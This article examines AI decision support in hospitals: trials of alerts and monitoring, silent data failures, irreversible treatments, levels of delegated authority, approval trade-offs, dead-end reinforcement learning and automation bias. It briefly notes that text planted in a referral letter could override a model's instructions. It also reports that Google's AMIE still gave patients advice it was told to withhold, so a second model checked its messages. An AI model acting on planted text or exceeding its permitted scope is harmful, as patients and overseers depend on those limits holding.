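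Doctors who rate notes may be rewarding better writing as well as better care, so a trial that follows the patients is a harder test. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported such a trial, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result slightly favoured the tool, but the difference was still small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians who had the tool again wrote better notes.

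Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 92% of them mostly or definitely sound. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it shows how clinicians respond to good alerts when left to their usual habits. It cannot rule out a modest benefit, because treatment rarely failed in either group.

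Individual patients may still gain a great deal. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. A few cases like this would hardly change the failure rate among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers.

### Trials on hospital wards

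The most encouraging recent trial tested CONCERN, a system that scores patterns in nurses' record-keeping. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more, sometimes before the vital signs have changed much. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system makes nurses' instincts visible to the whole team.

The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use CONCERN or continue as usual. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The original report also found that stays were 11% shorter, but a correction in 2026 reduced this to 4%. More patients in the CONCERN units moved unexpectedly to intensive care, perhaps because staff recognised their decline sooner.

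The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia tested a much simpler alert, based on a three-item bedside score for sepsis. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports that 45 wards in five hospitals started with silent alerts and switched to visible ones in random order. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days once staff could see the alerts. Hospitals may not need a complex model to benefit, and a simple score is easier to run and check inside a closed network.

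*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial of 15,965 patients in which software read heart tracings and warned physicians directly about patients at high risk of death. The trial met its main goal.

CoMET, which reported in 2026, found no improvement. It displayed patients' changing risk on screens near some beds but not others, and the screens could help only if someone looked at them. Staff also moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with screens, and tended to move the sicker ones in, which weakened the comparison.

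*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials and found no clear reduction in deaths from simple rules, predictive models or continuous monitoring. The estimates were very uncertain. For predictive models, the data were compatible with anything from 39% lower odds of death to more than double the odds. The main analysis also excluded CONCERN, which included intensive care units, and SCREEN, which counted deaths over 90 days. The review therefore gives reason to doubt general claims about AI monitoring, but it does not refute the two positive trials. Yin and colleagues advise hospitals to judge the whole process from data to response instead of choosing by type of algorithm.

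Studies comparing hospitals before and after they install alerts often show better results than the trials. At 11 hospitals in New Jersey, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after software began to call rapid response teams automatically, according to *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* in Becker's Hospital Review. Other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* found that deaths from serious infection fell at all four English trusts in the study after they introduced digital alerts. But after the researchers allowed for existing trends and changes in the patients, only one trust showed a significant fall linked to the alerts.

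### When a lost feed looks like a stable patient

A false alert at least brings someone to the bedside, whereas a lost feed may go unnoticed. If the link between the ward's monitors and the model had failed at one in the morning, and a program had filled the gap with the last known value, the surgical patient's heart rate would have stayed at 85 on the screen all night. No phone would have rung because the risk score would have stayed low.

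Data can also be missing when every machine is working. Epic's second version cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count. Across the four health systems, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that hour without a blood count, so they had no usable prediction. If a ward's screen lists only high-risk patients, it omits patients without a score as well as those with a low one. Staff who have learned to trust the list may check the unscored patients less often, which is a form of automation bias.

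In Penda's first design, the screen showed nothing when the software had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda then added a green tick to show that the review had run. Responses still became much slower when many clinicians used the tool at once. Penda's managers learned this by sitting with clinicians at work, not from tests before the launch. On a hospital ward, an alert that arrives after the doctor has left is nearly as bad as a lost one, so the system should measure how long alerts take to arrive, as well as whether they arrive.

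Several checks can reveal a silent failure, but each has a blind spot.

| Check | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Show the age of the latest reading beside each score, and replace old scores with "no data" | One patient's feed has stopped | Old readings that arrive with new times |
| Compare the monitored patients with the hospital's bed list every hour | A patient the software is not following | A patient linked to someone else's sensor |
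| Send a signal every minute to a separate machine, which sounds an alarm if the signal stops | The model's server has crashed | A server that is running but receives no data |
| Send an invented patient's dangerous readings through the chain to a test phone | A break in the shared path from data to alert | A fault on one ward or in one sensor |
| Compare the number of alerts with the usual number | A widespread loss of data | A fault on one ward |

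The last check is weak on a single ward because days without alerts are normal. If a ward averages five alerts a week and they occur independently, it will have none on about 49% of days (e^(−5/7) ≈ 0.49), so a day without alerts is little evidence of a fault. Twenty such wards would average about 14 alerts a day, and the chance of a day with none is less than one in a million. Counting alerts across the whole hospital can therefore reveal a total failure within a day, but finding a fault on one ward requires checking the readings themselves.

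In a closed network, hospital staff have to run these checks themselves and be on call at night to respond. When a check fails, the software should show the ward which patients it has stopped monitoring, so that nurses can go back to taking their measurements by hand.

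## Which clinical actions cannot be undone, and when approval is worth the delay

Nurses can take over when monitoring software fails, but a wrong treatment may be impossible to undo. If the surgical patient had received the antibiotic in the draft order despite the allergy, the doctor could have stopped further doses and treated the reaction, but she could not have removed the drug already in the blood.

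An action is irreversible if staff cannot undo its effect on the patient, or cannot do so before it causes harm. How close an action is to irreversible depends on whether staff can reverse its effect, how quickly they can do so, and how much the reversal would harm the patient.

| Action | Can staff reverse the effect? | How fast? | Cost to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a wrong note | Yes, unless someone has already acted on it | Minutes | Usually none |
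| Taking a blood test | No, but the body replaces the blood | Days to weeks | A needle prick, and perhaps more tests if the result misleads |
| Giving too much insulin | They cannot remove it, but glucose counteracts it | Minutes once someone notices, though the danger can last for hours | Little if caught early; otherwise seizures, brain damage or death |
| Stopping an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots | They can restart the drug, but cannot undo a stroke from a clot that formed meanwhile | Hours to days, depending on the drug | None if no clot forms; otherwise perhaps permanent disability |
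| Giving a clot-dissolving drug | Only partly, by stopping it and giving products that help blood to clot | Often too slowly to prevent damage | Disability or death if the brain bleeds |
| Operating | Sometimes, with another operation, but a removed organ is gone | Weeks or months | A second anaesthetic and new risks |
| Giving a radiation dose | No | Never | A very small cancer risk from one scan; possible lasting tissue damage from a treatment dose |

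Glucose compensates for the insulin but does not remove it from the body, so it does not restore the patient to the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, draw the same distinction for software agents. They count a change as fully restorable only if a complete copy of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A corrected note can meet all three conditions, but a record sent to the wrong person cannot, because deleting the message does not make the recipient forget it.

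Glucose also helps only if somebody notices the overdose. Detection is therefore part of what Liu and Liu (2026) call recoverability in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a paper on machines that act physically on patients. They ask whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or compensate for it, and whether its consequences are limited. They argue that even a machine that performs a task well should get less authority if its likely failures are hard to recover from. Nobody has yet tested their proposed framework.

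### From the order to the injection

An order is only an entry in the record, and a doctor can cancel it until someone carries it out. Suppose she signs for a clot-dissolving drug at 10:00 and a nurse injects it at 10:12. Cancelling the order after that would change the record but would not undo the injection. A programmer who looked only at the record system might class "place order" as reversible because it has a matching "cancel order" command, but the order is reversible only until the nurse gives the drug.

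*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) states that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A senior doctor's approval of an injection may make a mistake less likely, but it doesn't make the injection any easier to reverse. Review therefore has to come early. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, recommends placing human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions instead of adding a nominal check at the end.

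Undoing a change in the record can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi found in tests that restoring a saved copy of a file after an agent's mistake erased any edits someone else had made in the meantime. Restoring last night's medication list could likewise erase an allergy that a nurse recorded this morning. A more careful method reversed the agent's change and kept the other person's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but it did not try to resolve overlapping edits.

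People also disagree about how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, with 333 in the safest class and 115 in the least reversible. When one of them reviewed a sample with an AI's help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the originals and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. A hospital that sorts its own actions should expect similar disagreements, and it is better to have them before the software goes live.

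### When waiting does the harm

Failing to act can also cause irreversible harm. When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, cells die until blood flows again. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* estimates that each minute of delay destroys about 1.9 million neurons in a typical large-artery stroke.

The same review cites a pooled analysis of nine randomised trials of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, with 6,756 patients. Treatment within 3 hours raised the odds of a good outcome by about 75%, and treatment between 3 and 4.5 hours raised them by 26%. The relative increase in fatal brain bleeding was similar however late treatment came, so a patient who waits takes a similar risk for a smaller benefit.

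If stroke treatment is delayed too long, the chance to give it is lost. The 2026 US guideline recommends clot-dissolving drugs within four and a half hours, and up to nine hours for selected patients with advanced imaging, according to Patient Care Online's *Updated Stroke Guideline Signals Shift in Early Management and Treatment Eligibility* (2026). But giving the drug to the wrong patient can do equally irreversible harm. In *Optimizing Stroke Pathways*, an audit of 310 stroke patients, 6 of the 96 who received the drug had a brain bleed with symptoms. Waiting when in doubt is therefore no safer a rule for stroke than treating when in doubt.

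For sepsis, the harm from delay is less certain. The belief that every hour matters comes in large part from a 2006 study of 2,154 patients with septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. *Sepsis Stewardship* reports that survival in that study fell by an average of 7.6% with each hour's delay in giving antibiotics. It also describes a later study of 17,990 patients, in which the risk of death rose steadily from the first hour to the sixth.

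Other evidence is weaker. *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever* reviewed 42 articles, eight of which found a link between timing and deaths only for certain patients or cut-off times. In *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, which covers about 15,300 patients, the death rate was 15% lower for patients who got antibiotics in the first hour and 18% lower for those who got them in the second than for those who waited more than three hours, after adjustment for severity and other differences. The fastest treatment therefore showed no extra advantage. Among 19,515 children in *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, deaths from sepsis rose when antibiotics came more than five and a half hours after arrival.

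Researchers cannot ethically make patients wait at random, so these findings come from records, which can mislead in either direction. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, which makes speed look less useful than it is. Patients with unusual symptoms are diagnosed late and may do badly for other reasons, which makes delay look more harmful than it is. The evidence supports treating septic shock immediately and avoiding delays of several hours in any sepsis, but it does not show that a twenty-minute wait for a doctor's approval usually causes deaths.

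### Five levels of authority

How much approval can delay treatment depends on what the software may do without it. Liu and Liu's *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (2026) divides the software's authority into five levels. The illustrative examples here are not from the paper.

| Level | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Find and present information | Show the patient's last three potassium results |
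| A1: advisory decision support | Recommend or warn | Suggest that the patient may need potassium |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that a clinician must approve | Draft the potassium order for a doctor to sign |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Act alone within set limits | Order a standard potassium dose when the result falls in a set range |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt what it does | Adjust a patient's heart medicines and potassium for months |

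A level applies to one task and action in one workflow, not to a whole product. The same model on the same server could be at A0 for potassium results and A2 for potassium orders, so a hospital that asks a supplier whether its system is "autonomous" is asking too broad a question.

Liu and Liu stress two boundaries. One is between A1 and A2, where the software starts to prepare orders that can be carried out. A doctor who reads "consider potassium" still has to choose the dose, route and timing. Once a draft fills these in, she can accept them all with one click, and a wrong dose will reach the patient unless she spots it. Liu and Liu therefore require case-by-case authorisation, which means explicit and informed approval of the particular case before the order goes out.

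The step from A2 to A3 removes that approval. Instead, the hospital gives standing authorisation, which means it approves a class of actions once, within fixed limits. Because no clinician reviews the patient before each dose, the limits must exclude in advance every patient for whom a clinician would have refused it. In the potassium example, they must exclude patients with failing kidneys, for whom an ordinary dose can be dangerous. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the step from advice to delegated execution as the critical one.

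Liu and Liu want hospitals to write down what each system may do and under what conditions, much as they do for nurses and pharmacists. They also want staff to be able to withdraw an authority when those conditions no longer hold. They regard higher levels as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right choice. Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues (2025) favour delegation more strongly in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*. They propose that AI handle some cases alone, according to defined criteria, and support clinicians on the rest. They expect this to save review time and give better overall results than existing ways of combining people and AI. Both papers make arguments about how to delegate, but neither provides evidence that delegated treatment is safe.

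### When approval is worth the delay

A hospital can choose between A2 and A3 for a given action by comparing the harm that approval prevents with the harm it causes. The comparison needs seven quantities:

- p, the chance that the software's proposal is wrong
- r, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches
- H, the harm of carrying out a wrong proposal
- c, the harm to the patient from each hour of delay
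- d, the delay in hours
- f, the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses
- B, the benefit the patient loses when that happens

If the software acts alone, wrong proposals cause an expected harm of p·H. A reviewer who catches a share r of them prevents p·r·H. Approval costs something when the proposal was right, which happens with probability 1 − p. The patient then waits for a treatment that was correct all along, at a cost of c·d, and may lose it altogether, at an expected cost of f·B. Approval pays when

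p·r·H > (1 − p)(c·d + f·B)

This example uses invented numbers, with all harms on one arbitrary scale: p = 0.05, r = 0.6, H = 100, c = 2, d = 0.5, f = 0.02 and B = 20. The reviewer prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of harm and causes 0.95 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.33, so approval is worth the delay. Changing one or two of the numbers can reverse this result.

| Case | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Does approval pay? |
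|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers, half-hour delay | 3.00 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Two-hour delay | 3.00 | 4.18 | No |
| Milder action (H = 20), half-hour delay | 0.60 | 1.33 | No |
| Milder action (H = 20), five-minute delay | 0.60 | 0.54 | Yes, barely |
| Reviewer catches only 20% of errors | 1.00 | 1.33 | No |
| Software is wrong 1% of the time | 0.60 | 1.39 | No |

With the starting numbers, approval is no longer worth the delay after about 83 minutes. A night doctor who covers four wards could easily take that long. The hospital could then let the software act alone, or it could let the doctor review the draft remotely. The five-minute case shows that fast approval can be worthwhile even for a mild action. The same reasoning applies to stroke, where H and c are both high. Either an error or a delay can kill, which is a reason to have the reviewer ready before the scan is finished.

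The case for approval weakens as software makes fewer errors. With the other starting numbers unchanged, approval is no longer worth the delay once the error rate falls below about 2.3%. If a wrong action did ten times as much harm, the threshold would be about 0.23%, so irreversible actions should be the last to go without approval. Few current systems are near either figure on difficult orders. Kimi K2.6 failed 83% of the PhysicianBench tasks. Many of those failures would have harmed nobody, but a hospital could not reasonably assume an error rate as low as 5%.

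The catch rate, r, is the number hospitals are most likely to overestimate, and it needs measuring with real reviewers. It also changes with the number of requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get too many requests start to click "approve" by reflex. It recommends blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. An approval that is barely worthwhile on its own may therefore do net harm, because it uses up attention that reviewers need for the next, more dangerous order.

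The inequality leaves out a good deal else:

- It assumes that each hour of delay does the same harm, whereas a stroke patient can lose the chance of treatment when the time window closes.
- It charges nothing for delay when the proposal is wrong, though that patient may be waiting for a different treatment.
- The patient may change while the order waits. A dose that was right at midnight may be wrong at two, so an old draft should expire or go through its checks again.
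- Reviewing takes the doctor away from other patients.
- It treats errors as separate events, but a faulty update could repeat one mistake in every patient on a ward. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for hospital leaders, warns that failures of AI that acts are faster and harder to trace than a clinician's misreading of advice.
- It works with averages, and says nothing about consent, legal responsibility or who bears the harm. The law may require an approval that does not pay.

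Staff can sometimes prepare for treatment while they wait for approval. While a doctor considers a draft antibiotic order, a nurse working under existing authority can take blood cultures and bring the drug to the bedside. This removes much of the delay if the doctor approves the order, and the patient has lost only a little blood if the doctor refuses.

### Medical dead-ends

A treatment can also do harm by leaving the patient in a condition that no later treatment can fix. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead-end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. The patient may still live for hours or days, and doctors may continue treatment during that time. The opposite is a rescue state, from which the patient will recover if doctors choose the right treatment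 at each step.

Most research of this kind looks for the best treatment. Fatemi and colleagues looked for treatments to avoid, since old records seldom contain enough variety to identify the best one but may show that a particular choice tends to end badly. They propose the following rule for a treatment *a* given to a patient in state *s*:

if P(s, a) + F(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

The rule π ≤ 1 − (P + F) limits how often a treatment policy may choose a treatment (π), given the chance that the treatment leads to a dead-end (P) or directly to death (F). If the combined chance is 80%, the policy may choose the treatment at most 20% of the time. If it is 100%, the policy may never choose it. The rule is useful only before a patient reaches a dead-end, because after that it excludes every treatment equally.

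To estimate the chances, the team used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from sequences of actions and their results. One neural network learned from a score of −1 for each death and 0 for everything else. Fatemi and colleagues prove that this network's ideal output, with the minus sign removed, equals the chance of death after the treatment if the patient gets the best possible care from then on. An output of −0.8 therefore means the patient has at most a 20% chance of survival, and keeping the treatment's share at or below 20% satisfies the rule. A second network, which learned from a score of +1 for each recovery, served as a check.

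The team applied the method to the intensive-care records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted treatment into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They tested the networks on a fifth of the patients, whose records they had not used for training.

Among patients who died, the networks raised a red flag on more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. About 33% of these patients stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the first flag, when the networks rated other available treatments as safer. Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that some dead-ends were preventable.

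A red flag means much less than the name "dead-end" implies. Fatemi and colleagues set the thresholds at −0.25 and 0.75, the values that best separated survivors from non-survivors. They flagged a patient's condition when the middle-ranked treatment had an estimated chance of death of at least 25% and an estimated chance of recovery of at most 75%. They warn against reading a flag as a certain dead-end or ever using one alone to deny a patient treatment.

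### What old records cannot show

Records contain outcomes only for the treatments patients received, as *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) points out. If doctors almost never withheld vasopressors from patients in deep shock, no amount of computing can determine from their records whether withholding the drugs would have helped.

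Severity makes this worse because the sickest patients get the strongest treatments and die most often, so software may attribute deaths caused by the illness to the treatment. *medR* (2026) notes that in intensive care, a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite the best.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how convincing such an error can look. Rhee trained software on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose anti-clotting drugs. Under a standard evaluation method, its choices beat the doctors' by 0.0101 on the study's outcome scale, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When Rhee removed the part of the outcome that the patient's condition on arrival already predicted, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. The study concerns different drugs and a different illness, but Fatemi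 and colleagues also trained their system on final outcomes without such a correction.

Before the first flag, the survivors and non-survivors the researchers compared had similar severity scores and similar estimates from the networks, which they say rules out the idea that the two groups were different from the start. But the patients could still have differed in ways the data didn't record, such as mottled skin or growing confusion that a doctor at the bedside might have seen.

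The definition of death is another weakness. The team used the last record of each patient who died, including cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. Software trained on such records may learn which patients doctors gave up on. If doctors then relied on it to decide whom to stop treating, those patients would die and the new records would seem to confirm the prediction. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) name this danger in the title of their paper, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

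The four-hour blocks may also matter. In a simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that treatment software trained on fixed time steps adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular intervals, as they do on a real ward. Tests on records cut into the same fixed steps did not reveal the problem.

Later work has improved the warnings more than it has answered these objections. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi estimated the range of possible outcomes for each treatment and judged the treatment by the average of the worst ones. They also penalised optimistic estimates for treatments that are rare in the records. Their method raised warnings about ten hours earlier than the original and had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.66. Adding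 only the penalty to the original method raised its AUC to 0.77, so much of the gain in AUC did not depend on the more elaborate model. The more cautious method can also flag more patients who would have survived. Killian and colleagues do not claim that the flagged treatments caused the deaths.

Other researchers have tried to learn limits on treatment directly. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) describes software that infers from records which patient states are unsafe and penalises treatments that lead to them. In tests on sepsis data, it eliminated excessive doses and sudden changes of dose, as the researchers had defined them. Those tests also relied on past records.

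A hospital could reasonably use a dead-end warning at level A1 to prompt a senior doctor to recheck a planned dose. If the warning is wrong, the doctor loses a few minutes. Withdrawing treatment on the basis of the same estimate would mean taking an irreversible action because of an uncertain prediction.

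## How human authorisation works, and how it fails

If a hospital lets software draft orders but not sign them (level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale), it depends on the approval step to catch mistakes. That step consists of permissions and rules in the health record system, plus a clinician who has to read the draft.

The software has its own account, so the log shows which entries it made. The account can read patients' records and save draft orders, but it cannot sign an order or change a signed one. A doctor must never let the software use her login, because it could then sign orders, and the log would show them as hers.

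Each draft includes the drug, dose, route and timing, the reason for the order, and the supporting data with the time of each measurement. The record system sends the draft to one named clinician whose privileges cover that drug. If it went to the whole team, everyone might assume that someone else had checked it. The clinician can approve the draft, edit it and sign her own version, or refuse it. If she does nothing, the draft stays unsigned and goes to another doctor after a set time. The log keeps every version, with the name of the person who decided and when.

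An approval covers one order for one patient. It expires after a fixed period, or sooner if the patient's condition changes in a way that matters for that drug.

Other controls limit the damage if the clinician makes a mistake. With a dose cap, the record system rejects any order above a fixed amount, whoever signs it. For the most dangerous drugs, a second person, usually a pharmacist, checks the order before the nurse gives the drug. A colleague's signature can be as persuasive as a machine's suggestion, so this check works best if the pharmacist looks at the patient's data before seeing that a doctor has signed.

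Ward staff also need a way to stop the software. One command should remove its permission to draft orders and suspend every order it has drafted, approved or not, that nobody has carried out yet. If the hospital uses a separate account for monitoring, alerts can continue.

### One potassium order

Suppose a quick analyser on the ward shows at 06:00 that a patient's potassium is 2.9 millimoles per litre, low enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. The software drafts an order for 20 millimoles of potassium chloride by drip over two hours. The draft lists the new result and yesterday's creatinine, a blood marker that rises when the kidneys fail. The creatinine was normal, at 80 micromoles per litre, and the dose is below the cap. The doctor reads the draft at 06:20 and signs it. Under the hospital's rules for potassium, her approval lasts two hours but lapses sooner if creatinine rises by more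 than half.

At 06:40 the main laboratory reports today's creatinine, which is 210. Failing kidneys clear potassium slowly, so the approved dose could now be dangerous. The record system suspends the order and alerts the doctor and the nurse. When the nurse scans the bag at the bedside five minutes later, the scanner shows the order is no longer valid. The patient's potassium is still low, so the doctor may sign a new order for a smaller dose with closer heart monitoring.

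If the nurse had started the drip at 06:30, suspending the order would not have stopped the pump. The patient would have received less than 2 of the 20 millimoles by 06:40, but the pump would deliver the rest unless someone stopped it at the bedside. The alert therefore has to include an instruction to stop the drip, and the software should keep calling the nurse until she confirms that she has.

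Somebody has to choose the conditions for each drug in advance. Results arrive all day, and if every new one cancelled every approval, the doctor would spend the morning re-signing the same orders. If the pharmacists had forgotten to list creatinine, the potassium order would have stayed valid.

### Why the limits belong in the record system

A hospital could write the same limits into the model's instructions, telling it never to exceed a certain dose or sign an order. The model would probably follow them nearly all the time, but instructions only make a forbidden action less likely, and text planted in a referral letter might override them. If the software's account doesn't have permission to sign orders, the record system rejects any attempt to sign one, whatever the model writes.

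Google's experience with AMIE, a language-model system that interviews patients about their symptoms, shows the limits of instructions. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, told a version of AMIE not to give patients individual medical advice. They considered this insufficient, so they added a second language model that checked each message and rewrote any that contained advice. Even then, evaluators judged only 90% of the conversations free of advice, although they found no definite breach in the others. A simple rule in the software could not have replaced the second model, because advice is hard to define and therefore much harder to check for than a dose or a signature.

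Doctors at a Shanghai hospital withdrew or changed more of the prescriptions flagged by a rule-based program when the program set stricter limits. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions flagged in 2024. Doctors withdrew or changed 0.99% before they went out when the program only showed a reminder, 54.2% when they had to revise the prescription or write a reason, and 96.9% when the program blocked the prescription until they revised it. The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the type of problem probably explains some of the gap.

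The Shanghai system also had a weak second-person check. If a pharmacist was online, the program sent her the prescriptions that doctors had defended in writing. If she did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went out. This time limit ran out in 295 of 1,384 reviews, and 221 of those prescriptions reached the patient. Doctors could also override a pharmacist's refusal by writing another reason. They did so 60 times, and 58 of those prescriptions went out. A reviewer's failure to respond should never count as approval of an order drafted by AI.

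A limit in the record system catches only the errors its rule covers. Until April 2024, the Shanghai program flagged between two and four wrong doses of a common nasal spray each month. Pharmacists then revised the dosing rule for children, and in May the program flagged 3,022. The earlier rule had missed nearly all of the wrong doses, even though it worked as written.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

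No dose cap would catch a plausible dose of the wrong drug, so the clinician has to notice the error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how well doctors notice a language model's errors. The 44 doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

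The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the comparison group, which had good AI advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably larger. But no group worked without AI, so some of the difference may reflect help that the first group didn't get rather than harm from bad advice.

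In another experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 skin doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After answering, they saw the answer of an AI called CORA, with its sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second try, since no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

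The citations helped doctors when CORA was right but misled them when it was wrong. In 48 cases, a doctor had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. Doctors gave up their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because doctors who already doubted their answers may have read the sources more generously. Still, a draft order with a relevant-looking guideline attached could be more dangerous than one with no reference.

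AI advice can cause more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

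The worst results come from mammography. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real products should be wrong less often than this simulated one, but rarer errors might be harder to notice.

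Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

A trial with real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A program trained to tell the two groups apart did little better than chance, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ detectably. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but a group comparison could miss occasional cases where a doctor accepted a wrong suggestion.

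### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have used a simpler kind of review for decades, in which the record system warns a doctor about a drug she is ordering. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. They typically close an on-screen alert within about three seconds, which is long enough to read about a dozen words.

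Many overrides are correct, because many alerts are wrong or irrelevant. EHRIntelligence describes a study of kidney-related alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, in which clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a different dose. Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* reports on an analysis of several alert types at a 793-bed teaching hospital. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care and judged a sample of overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often.

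| Source and type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| EHRIntelligence: kidney-related dose changes | 100% | 90.5% |
| Becker's Hospital Review: all types studied | 73.3% | About 60% |
| Becker's Hospital Review: kidney-related alerts only | Not given | 2.2% |
| *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*: drug interactions | 60% | 68.2% of the sample |

The two rows on kidney-related alerts show that an override rate means little on its own. In Boston, only 12.5% of the dose-change alerts were appropriate, so ignoring them was usually sensible. In the other analysis, doctors were nearly always wrong to ignore the kidney-related alerts. A hospital has to review a sample of decisions to know whether its doctors are right to override alerts. The reasons doctors enter may not help, since O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common ones such as "Will monitor"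 explain little.

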